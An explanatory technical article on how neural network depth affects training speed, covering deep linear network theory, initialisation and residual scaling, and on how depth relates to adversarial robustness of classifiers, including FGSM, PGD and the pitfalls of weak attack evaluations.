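# Network depth, training time and adversarial instability

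## Depth, training time and adversarial instability defined

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next, and the network's depth is the number of layers an input goes through in sequence. Depth matters for training, in which a computer adjusts the network to fit examples, and for security, because an attacker can often make a network err by changing its input very slightly. People often claim that more layers shorten training and make a network easier to attack. Most of the evidence on both claims comes from image classifiers and small networks.

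Each claim holds only under certain conditions. *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (Arora, Cohen and Hazan, 2018) showed that extra layers can accelerate training even when they don't expand what the network can express. The theory covers networks without nonlinear parts, and in regression problems that penalise an error by its p-th power, the acceleration appeared only for p greater than 2, which excludes ordinary least squares (p = 2).

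*Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) concludes that as models get deeper, their vulnerability grows faster than their accuracy, though it found a 152-layer image classifier only marginally more susceptible than a related 18-layer one. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) found that depth clearly reduced robustness on network traffic records but made little difference on images of handwritten digits. *Robustness in deep learning* (2022) found that depth helps against small random changes only under certain initialisations. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports that going from 152 to 338 layers improved robustness by 2.4% when the training images contained attacks.

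### Layers, depth and width

The plainest kind of layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$:

$$h_j = \phi(W_j h_{j-1} + b_j)$$

Here $h_0$ is the input to the network, $h_j$ is the output of layer $j$, and $W_j$ and $b_j$ are that layer's weights and constants. A popular choice for $\phi$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without $\phi$, a single layer could compute anything that a hundred layers can, since a product of matrices is another matrix. Arora and colleagues worked with linear networks because any gain in speed there cannot come from greater expressive power.

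Width is the number of units in a layer or, in image networks, the number of channels. Depth and width both change across the digit classifiers that elShehaby and Matrawy trained. Their shallowest network sends 784 pixel values through one hidden layer of 64 units to 10 outputs. Their deepest has five hidden layers, with 64, 128, 512, 128 and 64 units. Going from three hidden layers to four adds the 512-unit layer, which is four times as wide as any earlier layer, so a difference between those two networks could come from depth or from width.

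Conventions for counting depth also differ. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) started from WideResNet-34-10. The 34 is the number of layers, made up of three stages of five two-layer blocks plus four fixed layers. The 10 is a factor that multiplies the width. They vary "depth" by changing the number of blocks in a stage, so one unit of depth in their results is two layers.

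### How a network trains

Training begins with random weights and a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the right answers. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$W_j \leftarrow W_j - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_j}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each update. Backpropagation computes the derivatives by applying the chain rule to the last layer and working back to the first, using each layer's result for the layer before it. In practice, each update, called a training step, uses a small batch of examples.

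The backward pass multiplies the signal by a factor at every layer, so these factors compound with depth. Over a hundred layers, a factor of 0.9 per layer leaves about 0.003% of the signal, while a factor of 1.1 makes it grow almost 14,000-fold. The early layers then get almost no correction in the first case and an extremely large one in the second. One remedy is critical initialisation, a choice of starting weights that keeps signals from growing or shrinking exponentially with depth.

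Another is the residual connection, a path that adds a block's input to its output, so that the block computes $x + F(x)$ and $F$ only has to learn a correction. When $F$ is close to zero, the signal passes through almost unchanged, both forwards and backwards. Residual networks, or ResNets, consist mostly of these blocks.

### Three measures of training time

"Faster training" can refer to steps (the number of weight updates), clock time (hours on given hardware) or compute (the total number of arithmetic operations). If a shallow network reaches a target accuracy in 10,000 steps that take 0.1 seconds each, and a deeper one reaches it in 6,000 steps that take 0.25 seconds each, the deeper network needs 40% fewer steps but 50% more clock time.

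Operation count does not determine training time either. Modern hardware can compute the units within a layer in parallel, but it must compute the layers in order, so a deep, narrow network may take longer than a shallow, wide one with the same operation count. *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020) rejected both step counts and operation counts as substitutes for clock time, because step counts leave out the extra computation a bigger model needs and operation counts leave out how much faster parallel work is than sequential work. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) enlarged a small image model once by adding layers and once by widening them. Which version was more efficient depended on the measure they used.

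Clock time also has a weakness, since it depends on the machine and the quality of the code. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) uses it anyway, on standardised hardware, but notes that counting steps is convenient when every step takes the same time. Adding layers breaks that condition because each step then takes longer. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), training time for a traffic classifier with 12 input features rose from about 7.5 seconds with one hidden layer to 31 seconds with five. These clock times don't show whether the deeper network needed more updates or only slower ones.

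Any of the three measures also needs a stated target. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report the autumn 2026 results of AlgoPerf, a benchmark that times training algorithms on fixed networks. They ranked 13 entries by clock time and then by steps, and a few entries with updates that take more computation did slightly better on steps. Relaxing the accuracy targets had a larger effect. When they were relaxed by 12%, one implementation of the algorithm Muon rose from sixth place to first. AlgoPerf compares algorithms rather than depths, but a claim that a deeper network "trains faster" could be reversed in the same way.

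### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, within a size limit, that an attacker chooses in order to make the network err. Adversarial instability is the tendency of the network's output to change greatly under such a perturbation. In the notation of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), the attacker may replace an input $x$ with any $x'$ whose distance from $x$ is at most $\epsilon$. For images, the usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, written $\|x'-x\|_\infty$.

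A common limit is 8/255. Digital images typically store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to eight levels. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range. Papers write this limit as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, depending on how they scale the pixels. The meaning of the limit also depends on the kind of data, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 on rescaled traffic records is not comparable with 0.1 on pixels.

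Real attackers don't have to stay within such a limit, and Carlini and colleagues describe the setting as "highly limited". They argue for using it anyway because a network that fails here will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings.

Changes this small can do damage because their effects add up across many inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a single unit that sums $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who pushes every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with $m = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$ the shift is about 0.96. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out in the sum.

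That calculation leads directly to their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $y$ is the correct label. The attacker computes the gradient by backpropagation, as in training, but holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input. The attacker then changes each pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss.

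One large step is the best possible only if the loss is close to linear over the whole allowed region. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

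The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit. The attack usually starts from a random point in the allowed region and is often repeated from other random points. Huang and colleagues tested their networks with 20 steps of 0.8/255 each. The steps total 16/255, enough to cross the region from one edge to the other.

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly when there is no attack. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a specified attack of a specified size. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) describes clean accuracy together with robust accuracy under PGD as the standard benchmark.

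A robust accuracy figure means little without the name of the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested one network, trained on attacked images (adversarial training), at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Clean accuracy was 87.3%. Robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Robust accuracy is also an average, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) stresses, so a high figure gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

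### Measuring sensitivity directly

Accuracy registers only whether the predicted class flipped. Two mathematical quantities describe how far the output moves, and a toy function with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show both:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \left(3\max(x_1, 0),\; 0.5\,x_2\right)$$

Let the outputs be the scores for classes A and B. The input-output Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. Wherever $x_1$ is positive it is

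$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and wherever $x_1$ is negative the 3 becomes 0. At the point (1, 2), then, a change of 0.1 in $x_1$ moves the output by 0.3, and the same change in $x_2$ moves it by 0.05. An attacker picks the first direction. Average sensitivity, the expected output change under a random small perturbation, lies in between, and in a network with thousands of inputs it can fall far below what an attacker achieves.

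The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number $K$ for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le K \, \|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. For the toy function, with ordinary straight-line distance, $K$ is 3. The Jacobian describes one point and the Lipschitz constant the worst pair anywhere, so they can disagree sharply. At (−1, 2) no very small change is stretched by more than 0.5, although $K$ is still 3. A large Lipschitz constant therefore does not prove that a network is fragile at the inputs people give it, and a small Jacobian at one input does not prove that the network is safe a short distance away.

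Whether a prediction flips also depends on the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest score. At (1, 2) the scores are 3 and 1, so if A is correct, the margin is 2 and an attacker has to eliminate all of it to flip the prediction.

### Why weak attacks mislead

The same toy function can look robust when it is not. Take the input (−0.1, 2), with scores 0 for A and 1 for B, and let B be correct. The attacker may change each input by up to 0.5. Since $x_1$ is negative, the gradient with respect to it is zero, and FGSM does not change it. FGSM lowers $x_2$ to 1.5, but B still scores higher, 0.75 to 0, so the network passes the test. However, the point (0.4, 1.5) is also within the limit, and the network misclassifies it, scoring A at 1.2 and B at 0.75.

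PGD from the original point gets stuck in the same way. From a random start, it has a 40% chance of beginning with $x_1$ above zero, where the gradient points towards the error. With 20 random starts, it would miss less than once in 20,000 trials. Researchers call it gradient masking when adversarial perturbations exist but the gradient gives the attack no useful direction towards them.

An attack can fail because it is weak rather than because the model is robust, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true one. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) showed in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that this limit can be far too high. Two published defences had each kept 75% accuracy under their original tests, but stronger attacks reduced one to below 10% and the other to 0%.

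Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one in part. They list very deep computation as one cause of masking, in which gradients vanish or explode until an attack cannot use them. This matters for comparisons of depth, since a deeper network might score better under attack only because its gradients are harder to use.

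Masking can also arise unintentionally. Networks trained against FGSM alone sometimes suffer a sudden drop to 0% accuracy under PGD, which *Fast is better than free* (2020) named catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) gives an example in which accuracy under FGSM jumped just as accuracy under PGD collapsed, so testing only with FGSM, the weaker attack, would have shown an improvement. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traced zero gradients in two classifiers of voting data, one of them a 20-layer ResNet, to the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

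Athalye and colleagues advise suspicion of a robustness result when a one-step attack beats a many-step one, when random search finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss, or when a larger $\epsilon$ does not make the attack more successful. Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacks tailored to the network under test, since standard attacks with default settings may not suit it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) still found robustness tests inconsistent, with mismatched models, unverified code and unequal computing budgets. The 2025 depth comparison by elShehaby and Matrawy used FGSM alone, so its accuracies under attack are upper limits, which may overstate robustness more at some depths than at others.

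## How added layers can shorten training

Suppose a ten-layer network reaches a low training loss in half the steps that a five-layer network needs. The extra layers may have made gradient descent more efficient. But the deeper network can also represent functions that the shallower one can't, so it may have trained faster because a better fit was available. Comparing ordinary networks doesn't separate the two explanations, because each added layer changes both how gradient descent behaves and which functions the network can represent.

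Linear networks avoid this problem, since extra layers don't let them represent anything new. Without the added constants, a linear network of depth $N$ computes

$$f(x) = W_e x, \qquad W_e = W_N W_{N-1} \cdots W_1$$

The loss depends on the layers only through their product $W_e$. As long as no hidden layer is too narrow, any difference in speed must come from how gradient descent changes $W_e$ when it adjusts the individual layers. Arora and colleagues worked out how $W_e$ changes.

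### From separate layers to one update

The simplest case has a single output and hidden layers one unit wide. The first layer is a vector $w$, each later layer is a number $a_j$, and $W_e = a_N \cdots a_2\, w$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $W_e$. Training a one-layer model would follow $g$ directly.

By the chain rule, gradient descent changes $w$ by $-\eta\,(a_N \cdots a_2)\,g$. That moves $W_e$ by

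$$-\eta\,(a_N \cdots a_2)^2\, g$$

Gradient descent also changes each $a_j$, which stretches or shrinks $W_e$ without turning it. The resulting movement is

$$-\eta\,\frac{(W_e \cdot g)}{a_j^2}\, W_e$$

Both expressions simplify if all layers have the same size. When steps are very small, the squared size of every layer changes at the same rate, so layers that start near zero stay closely matched. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, prove this for layers of any width. If each layer has size $r$, then $\|W_e\| = r^N$, and the multiplier in both expressions becomes $r^{2N-2}$, or $\|W_e\|^{2-2/N}$. Adding one term for the first layer and $N-1$ terms for the others gives

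$$W_e \leftarrow W_e - \eta\, \|W_e\|^{2-\frac{2}{N}} \left( g + (N-1)\, \mathrm{Pr}_{W_e}(g) \right)$$

where $\mathrm{Pr}_{W_e}(g)$ is the part of $g$ that lies along $W_e$. Arora and colleagues proved the same formula for wider hidden layers. Width drops out of it, and in their tests hidden layers of 1 unit and of 100 units converged at about the same rate.

A one-layer model follows the update $W_e \leftarrow W_e - \eta g$. Adding layers changes this update partly by multiplying the learning rate by a power of the weight norm. The power is 1 at depth 2 and 4/3 at depth 3, and it approaches 2 in very deep networks. When the norm is 10, this factor makes steps 10 times larger at depth 2 and about 22 times larger at depth 3. When the norm is below 1, it makes steps smaller.

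A depth-$N$ network also multiplies the part of the gradient $g$ along $W_e$ by $N$ and leaves the rest unchanged. If $W_e$ points along the first axis and $g$ is (1, 1), a depth-3 network updates $W_e$ as if the gradient were (3, 1).

This resembles momentum, a standard technique that adds a share of past updates to each new one, so that updates grow larger when they keep pointing in the same direction. A deep linear network keeps no record of past updates, but its weights started near zero, so $W_e$ is roughly the sum of every update so far. Updates that favour the direction of $W_e$ therefore favour the direction in which training has already moved, and the norm of $W_e$ measures how far it has moved.

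Adding a penalty term to the loss can't reproduce this update. Arora and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions and for depths above 2, no function of $W_e$ has this update as its gradient. They constructed a closed loop around which the update's line integral is nonzero, which is impossible for a gradient.

### An example with two weights

Larger steps along a familiar direction don't always help. Arora and colleagues illustrated a case where they do with two training examples, each of which involves only one of two weights. With a fourth-power loss,

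$$L(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac{1}{4}(w_1 - y_1)^4 + \tfrac{1}{4}(w_2 - y_2)^4$$

Let the targets be $y_1 = 1000$ and $y_2 = 1$, and let both weights start near zero. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies each weight's error $\Delta_i = w_i - y_i$ by $1 - \eta \Delta_i^2$ at every step. The error in $w_1$ starts at about 1,000, so training diverges unless $\eta$ is below 2/1000², or 0.000002. At that learning rate, the error in $w_2$ shrinks by at most 0.0002% per step, and cutting it from 1 to 0.1 takes about 25 million steps. Under squared loss, the multiplier would be $1 - \eta$ for both weights, so the large target would not force a small learning rate.

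In a depth-2 network the two weights share a step size. As $w_1$ approaches 1,000, so does the norm of $W_e$, and every step becomes about 1,000 times larger. By then the error in $w_1$ is small enough that large steps are safe, and they speed up the training of $w_2$. Arora and colleagues derived a speed-up of at least $y_1/(4\epsilon_1)$, where $\epsilon_1$ is the starting size of $w_1$. With $\epsilon_1 = 0.1$ that is a factor of 2,500, which reduces 25 million steps to about 10,000.

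Cohen and Razin explain that a loss with a power above 2 is steep far from the solution and flat near it. A fixed learning rate that is safe in the steep region is then far too small for the flat one, whereas the deep update can start slowly and speed up later. They state that the gain in such cases can be arbitrarily large.

These bounds describe an idealised case. The factor of 2,500 requires starting weights in the same proportion as the targets, so $W_e$ already points towards the solution. It also relies on steps much too large for the combined update, which was derived for small steps. The first step takes $w_1$ from 0.1 to about 1,000. If gradient descent instead updated the two layers separately at the same learning rate, that step would take each layer to about 1,600 and their product to about 2.5 million. The example shows how depth can help, but the size of the gain in a real network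 has to be measured experimentally.

### What the experiments found

Arora and colleagues trained linear networks to estimate ethanol concentration from gas sensor readings, using 2,565 examples with 128 features each. They first checked the formula by training a one-layer model with the combined update, and its loss curves closely followed those of real networks of depth 2 and 3.

Deeper networks converged faster when all networks used a learning rate of 0.001. This does not establish that depth accelerates training, because one rate may suit some depths better than others. When each depth used its fastest rate from a range of 0.00001 to 0.5, the deeper networks were slightly slower than a single layer under squared loss but much faster under fourth-power loss.

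Under fourth-power loss, a depth-3 network trained by plain gradient descent trained faster than a single layer using either of two methods designed to speed up training. These were AdaGrad, which adapts each weight's learning rate to its past gradients, and the related method AdaDelta. AdaGrad was a weak baseline here, since it was slower than plain gradient descent. Adam, which combines adaptive rates with momentum, was considerably faster than the depth-3 network. Adding layers to a model trained with Adam made it faster still, although that test used Adam's default learning rate for every network instead of the best rate for each.

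They also tested a small nonlinear network on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The network had convolutional layers, ReLUs and two dense layers. They replaced each dense layer's weight matrix with a product of two matrices, with no nonlinearity between them, so the network could represent the same functions as before. This added about 250,000 weights to the original 1.6 million, or roughly 15%. The training loss fell much faster per step, and the gap remained after they tuned the learning rate of each version separately. Changing the starting scale of the new matrices between 0.001 and 0.1 made almost no difference.

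This is their most practical result, because it used an ordinary classification loss and a training method that already included momentum. However, it concerns one small network, and the plot shows training loss per step, not clock time or accuracy on new images. Cohen and Razin cite four works from 2019 to 2021 that used the same technique in practical settings. Multiplying each pair of matrices together after training gives a network that takes no more computation to run than the original.

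### Why more layers can stall

Even where two or three layers help, ten may not, because the factor $\|W_e\|^{2-2/N}$ shrinks rapidly with depth when the initial weights are small. If every layer starts with size 0.01, the factor is 10⁻⁴ at depth 2, 10⁻¹² at depth 4 and 10⁻²⁸ at depth 8. The gradient that reaches $W_e$ is then too weak to move it.

Arora and colleagues saw this on the gas sensor task with fourth-power loss and starting weights of about 0.01. A depth-4 network made no visible progress for about 65,000 steps. A depth-8 network was still stuck after 100,000 steps, and it either stayed stuck or diverged at every learning rate they tried.

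They fixed the problem by adding 1 to the diagonal entries of each starting matrix. Each layer then starts close to the identity, which passes its input through unchanged, so the product of the matrices no longer vanishes. Both networks made progress immediately, and depth again shortened training. Such a layer is a linear version of a residual block. The comparison with momentum is looser here because $W_e$ no longer starts near zero and so isn't simply the sum of past updates.

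### Squared loss

The slight slowdown under squared loss agreed with an older result. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, followed the strength $u$ with which a deep linear network reproduces one pattern in the data, whose correct strength is $s$. With carefully aligned starting weights, and in the notation used above,

$$\frac{du}{dt} \propto N\, u^{2-\frac{2}{N}}\,(s-u)$$

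The largest stable learning rate falls in proportion to $1/N$. This cancels the factor $N$, which would otherwise make very deep networks learn almost instantly. The remaining factor, $u^{2-2/N}$, slows learning while $u$ is small. Even an infinitely deep network takes only a finite number of extra steps, inversely proportional to the starting strength.

Saxe and colleagues tested this on MNIST with linear networks of 3 to 100 layers, counting the input as a layer, and chose the best of 20 learning rates for each depth. The number of training steps rose with depth and then levelled off. This count leaves out the extra computation each step takes in a deeper network. The levelling off depended on the starting weights. With ordinary random weights, scaled to preserve the average size of signals, the number of steps kept growing.

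Their theory assumed that inputs vary equally in all directions, but real data usually varies more in some directions than in others. In photographs, for example, overall brightness varies much more than fine texture. Gradient descent on a linear model learns high-variance directions first, and the loss left in the low-variance directions determines how long the rest of training takes.

In *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) derived that, for data of this kind, loss follows a power of training time with an exponent that does not depend on depth. In *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) found that the exponent does depend on depth for some tasks. They traced the earlier result to a relation between weight growth and learning speed that holds for two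 layers, which Bordelon and Pehlevan had applied to any number of layers. They add that the two analyses use different settings, so the comparison is not exact.

The deciding quantity is a task exponent $p$, which has nothing to do with the power in the loss. If the directions in the data are ranked by variance, the $i$-th has variance proportional to $i^{-a}$, and the correct weight on it is proportional to $i^{-b}$. Then

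$$p = \frac{a + 2b - 1}{a}$$

The exponent $p$ describes how much of the task lies in directions where the data barely varies. Directions with variance below $\lambda$ account for a share of the loss roughly proportional to $\lambda^p$. Directions with less than a ten-thousandth of the top variance hold about 1% of the loss when $p = 0.5$, and about a hundred-millionth when $p = 2$. Watanabe and colleagues call tasks with $p$ below 1 difficult and those with $p$ above 1 easy.

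Their argument uses the same step factor as before. They define a rescaled time $\tau$ that runs faster when steps are effectively larger:

$$\frac{d\tau}{dt} = \|W_e\|^{2-\frac{2}{N}}$$

Measured in $\tau$, the loss falls as $\tau^{-p}$ at every depth. On a difficult task the weights keep growing as the network fits more low-variance directions, with $\|W_e\|^2$ proportional to $\tau^{1-p}$. Substituting this into the equation for $\tau$ and integrating makes $t$ proportional to $\tau^{(1+p(N-1))/N}$, and so

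$$\text{loss} \propto t^{-\frac{pN}{1+p(N-1)}} \qquad (p < 1)$$

On an easy task, the weights stop growing, the step factor approaches a constant, and the loss falls as $t^{-p}$ at any depth. When $p = 1$, depth affects only a logarithmic factor.

For $p = 0.5$, the exponent is 0.5 with one layer, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four. The table gives the time needed to reduce the loss by a factor of 100, ignoring constants and the initial phase in which the weights grow away from zero.

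| Depth | Time units at p = 0.5 | Time units at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 167 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 129 |
| 4 | 316 | 114 |
| 8 | 178 | 107 |

The first extra layer brings most of the gain, and the gain is small when $p$ is close to 1. For any difficult task, the exponent approaches 1 as depth grows but never reaches it, so a hundredfold cut always takes more than 100 units.

The initial phase, whose length Watanabe and colleagues call the escape time, can cancel the benefit of added layers. If $s$ is now the scale of the starting weights, the escape time is roughly constant at depth 1, proportional to $\log(1/s)$ at depth 2 and proportional to $s^{-(N-2)}$ at depth $N \geq 3$. With $s = 0.01$, and again ignoring constants, the escape time is about 5 units at depth 2, 100 at depth 3 and 10,000 at depth 4. At $p = 0.5$, the depth-4 network would take as long to escape as a single layer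 needs for the whole task. The idle depth-4 network in the gas sensor experiment was in this phase.

*The critical slowing down in training diffusion models* (2026) reports a similar break between two and three layers in models that generate data. Training time grew as a power law in system size with one layer, but logarithmically with two. With three or more identical layers, it again followed a power law.

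Larger starting weights avoid the long escape in the initial phase of training. Watanabe and colleagues proved that the depth-dependent exponents for difficult tasks also hold at the larger, standard scale, $s = 1$. The exponents become visible only when the data have many dimensions. In simulations with 128 to 8,192 input dimensions, the measured exponents moved towards the predicted ones as the dimension rose, but more slowly in deeper networks.

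### Training time at a fixed learning rate

This does not contradict the slowdown that Arora and colleagues measured under squared loss, because the two results compare different things. Time $t$ in the theory is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Watanabe and colleagues used the same learning rate at every depth within each experiment, while Arora and colleagues let each depth use its best rate.

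That choice matters because depth helps here by making steps larger as the weights grow, and a shallow network can also take larger steps at a higher learning rate. Watanabe and colleagues trained all the networks in an image experiment at a rate of 0.002. They had rescaled the inputs so that the largest variance was 1, and under squared loss a single layer is then stable at any rate below 2, a thousand times higher. A deep network can't use as high a rate, because its growing weights would make the steps unstable. The better exponent therefore applies to training at a fixed learning rate. It does not establish that a deeper network needs fewer steps when the learning rate is tuned for each depth, and under squared loss the tuned comparisons by Arora and colleagues and by Saxe and colleagues both suggest the opposite.

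The image experiment confirmed the predicted dependence on depth. Linear networks of depth 1 to 4 learned to separate aeroplanes from everything else in CIFAR-5M, a set of about five million small colour images. The estimated task exponent was 0.478, which makes the task difficult, and the loss fell more steeply with each added layer. The four loss curves nearly coincided when plotted against the rescaled time $\tau$, as they should if depth acts only through the step factor. Each curve came from a single random start.

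### Networks with nonlinear layers

The theory covers linear networks that learn a linear target with infinitely small steps. To test whether the pattern also holds in nonlinear networks, Watanabe and colleagues trained ReLU networks of depth 2 to 4 on artificial data for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. On a difficult task with $p = 0.6$, deeper networks had lower loss late in training. On an easy task with $p = 1.4$, the loss curves crossed and no depth was consistently better. The difference between the tasks was smaller than in linear networks. The target was still a linear function, so even the shallowest network could represent it without extra layers. Each curve again came from only one random start.

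Nonlinearity can also speed up training by itself. In *Gradient Descent as a Perceptron Algorithm*, Tyurin (2025) analysed a minimal two-layer model with a logistic loss, the usual loss for choosing between two classes. With $d$ input features, the nonlinear model needs on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ steps, apart from logarithmic factors, whereas linear models need at least on the order of $d$. For 10,000 features, that means about 100 steps instead of 10,000. The original confound is partly present in this comparison, because the faster model also computes a different kind of function from the linear ones.

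## When added layers lengthen training

Extra layers add computation to each training step, so a network can need fewer steps and still take longer to train. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, estimate that training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, a word or word fragment in the training text. If every layer has the same width, doubling the number of layers doubles the weights they contain and so roughly doubles the arithmetic in each step.

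Wall-clock time tends to rise by a similar factor because the layers have to run in order. Very large training runs recover some of this time with a pipeline, as in *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a large language model. In the pipeline, different machines hold different groups of layers, and several small batches move through them at once. This keeps more machines busy but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic.

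### The break-even rule

A deeper network saves compute only if it cuts the number of steps by a larger factor than it raises the cost of each step:

$$\frac{\text{steps}_{\text{shallow}}}{\text{steps}_{\text{deep}}} > \frac{\text{cost per step}_{\text{deep}}}{\text{cost per step}_{\text{shallow}}}$$

The same rule applies to clock time, with seconds per step as the cost.

The formula of Watanabe and colleagues for difficult tasks gives one side of this comparison. Suppose training has to cut the loss by a factor $R$ at a fixed learning rate. Going from depth $N$ to depth $2N$ then divides the number of steps by

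$$R^{\frac{1-p}{2pN}}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and a hundredfold cut in the loss, going from depth 2 to depth 4 takes about 3.2 times fewer steps. If each step takes twice as much compute, the deeper network uses 37% less compute in total, but the two networks use the same amount for a 16-fold cut, and the shallower one uses less for any smaller cut.

The next doubling, from 4 layers to 8, reduces the steps needed for the same hundredfold cut by a factor of only 1.8, so compute rises by about 12%. The two depths would need the same compute for a 256-fold cut. When $p = 0.9$, even going from 2 layers to 4 reduces the steps by a factor of only 1.1, so compute rises by about three quarters.

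These figures overstate the benefit of depth in several ways. They leave out constants and the escape time, which can be very long when the starting weights are small. They also assume the same learning rate at every depth, whereas comparisons with tuned learning rates under squared loss found no saving in steps. Doubling the layers can also more than double the arithmetic per step. The networks that Watanabe and colleagues analysed have a single output, so their last layer is tiny. If the other layers are as wide as the input, a depth-2 network has one large matrix and a depth-4 network has three. The arithmetic per step then triples, and the 37% saving shrinks to about 5%.

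### Residual connections that start at zero

Deep networks can also need more steps when the training signal fades or explodes. Residual connections help, but their placement matters. *ANCRe* (2026) compares two shortcuts in deep linear networks with very small starting weights. When the shortcut skips every layer except the last, the loss falls at least exponentially with training time. When it skips only the first layer, the loss on some problems falls only as a power of training time, and the guaranteed slowdown worsens with depth.

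Even well-placed shortcuts leave open how strongly each block should contribute at the start. Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *ReZero is All You Need*, multiplied each block by a trainable number that starts at zero:

$$h_{j+1} = h_j + \gamma_j F_j(h_j), \qquad \gamma_j = 0 \text{ at the start}$$

Their toy example shows why it helps to start the layer multiplier at zero. In a network of $N$ one-unit layers that share a weight $w$ and a multiplier $\gamma$, the output is the input times $(1 + \gamma w)^N$. If $w$ and $\gamma$ both start at 1, a 32-layer network multiplies its input, and any small change to it, by about 4.3 billion. Gradient descent then needs a learning rate that shrinks exponentially with depth. If $\gamma$ starts at 0 instead, the network initially outputs its input unchanged. The first training step changes only $\gamma$, and the learning rate can shrink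 much more slowly with depth.

In tests by Bachlechner and colleagues, a 32-layer fully connected network with ReZero fitted the CIFAR-10 training images in 7 to 15 times fewer steps than three alternatives. All four networks used the same learning rate, so part of the gap may come from a rate that suited ReZero. A 12-layer transformer, the type of residual network behind most language models, reached a target on Wikipedia text in 8,800 steps with ReZero and 13,690 without it. At 64 layers the ordinary transformer diverged, while ReZero versions with 64 and 128 layers trained successfully. The researchers measured these speed-ups in steps or passes through the data, not clock time.

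ReZero made deep networks faster to train, but they still did not train faster than shallower ones. The table shows how many passes through the CIFAR-10 training data four image classifiers needed to reach 80% accuracy.

| Network | Without ReZero | With ReZero |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 20 ± 1 | 15 ± 2 |
| ResNet-110 | 23 ± 4 | 14 ± 1 |

The 110-layer network needed about as many passes as the 56-layer one to reach 80% accuracy, but each pass takes roughly twice the arithmetic, so it used about twice the compute. The extra layers lowered ReZero's final error on held-out images from 6.58% to 5.93%.

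After training, the average size of the multipliers was close to one divided by the number of layers. It was 0.09 in a 12-layer transformer and 0.02 in a 64-layer one.

### Shrinking each block as depth grows

A fixed rule can impose the same pattern from the start. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, studied transformers in which each block's contribution shrinks with depth:

$$h_{j+1} = h_j + N^{-\alpha} F_j(h_j)$$

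The exponent $\alpha$ lies between 0.5 and 1. At the start of training, the blocks make random, unrelated contributions whose variances add up. A factor of $1/\sqrt{N}$ is enough to keep their total bounded, which is why $\alpha$ can't be lower than 0.5.

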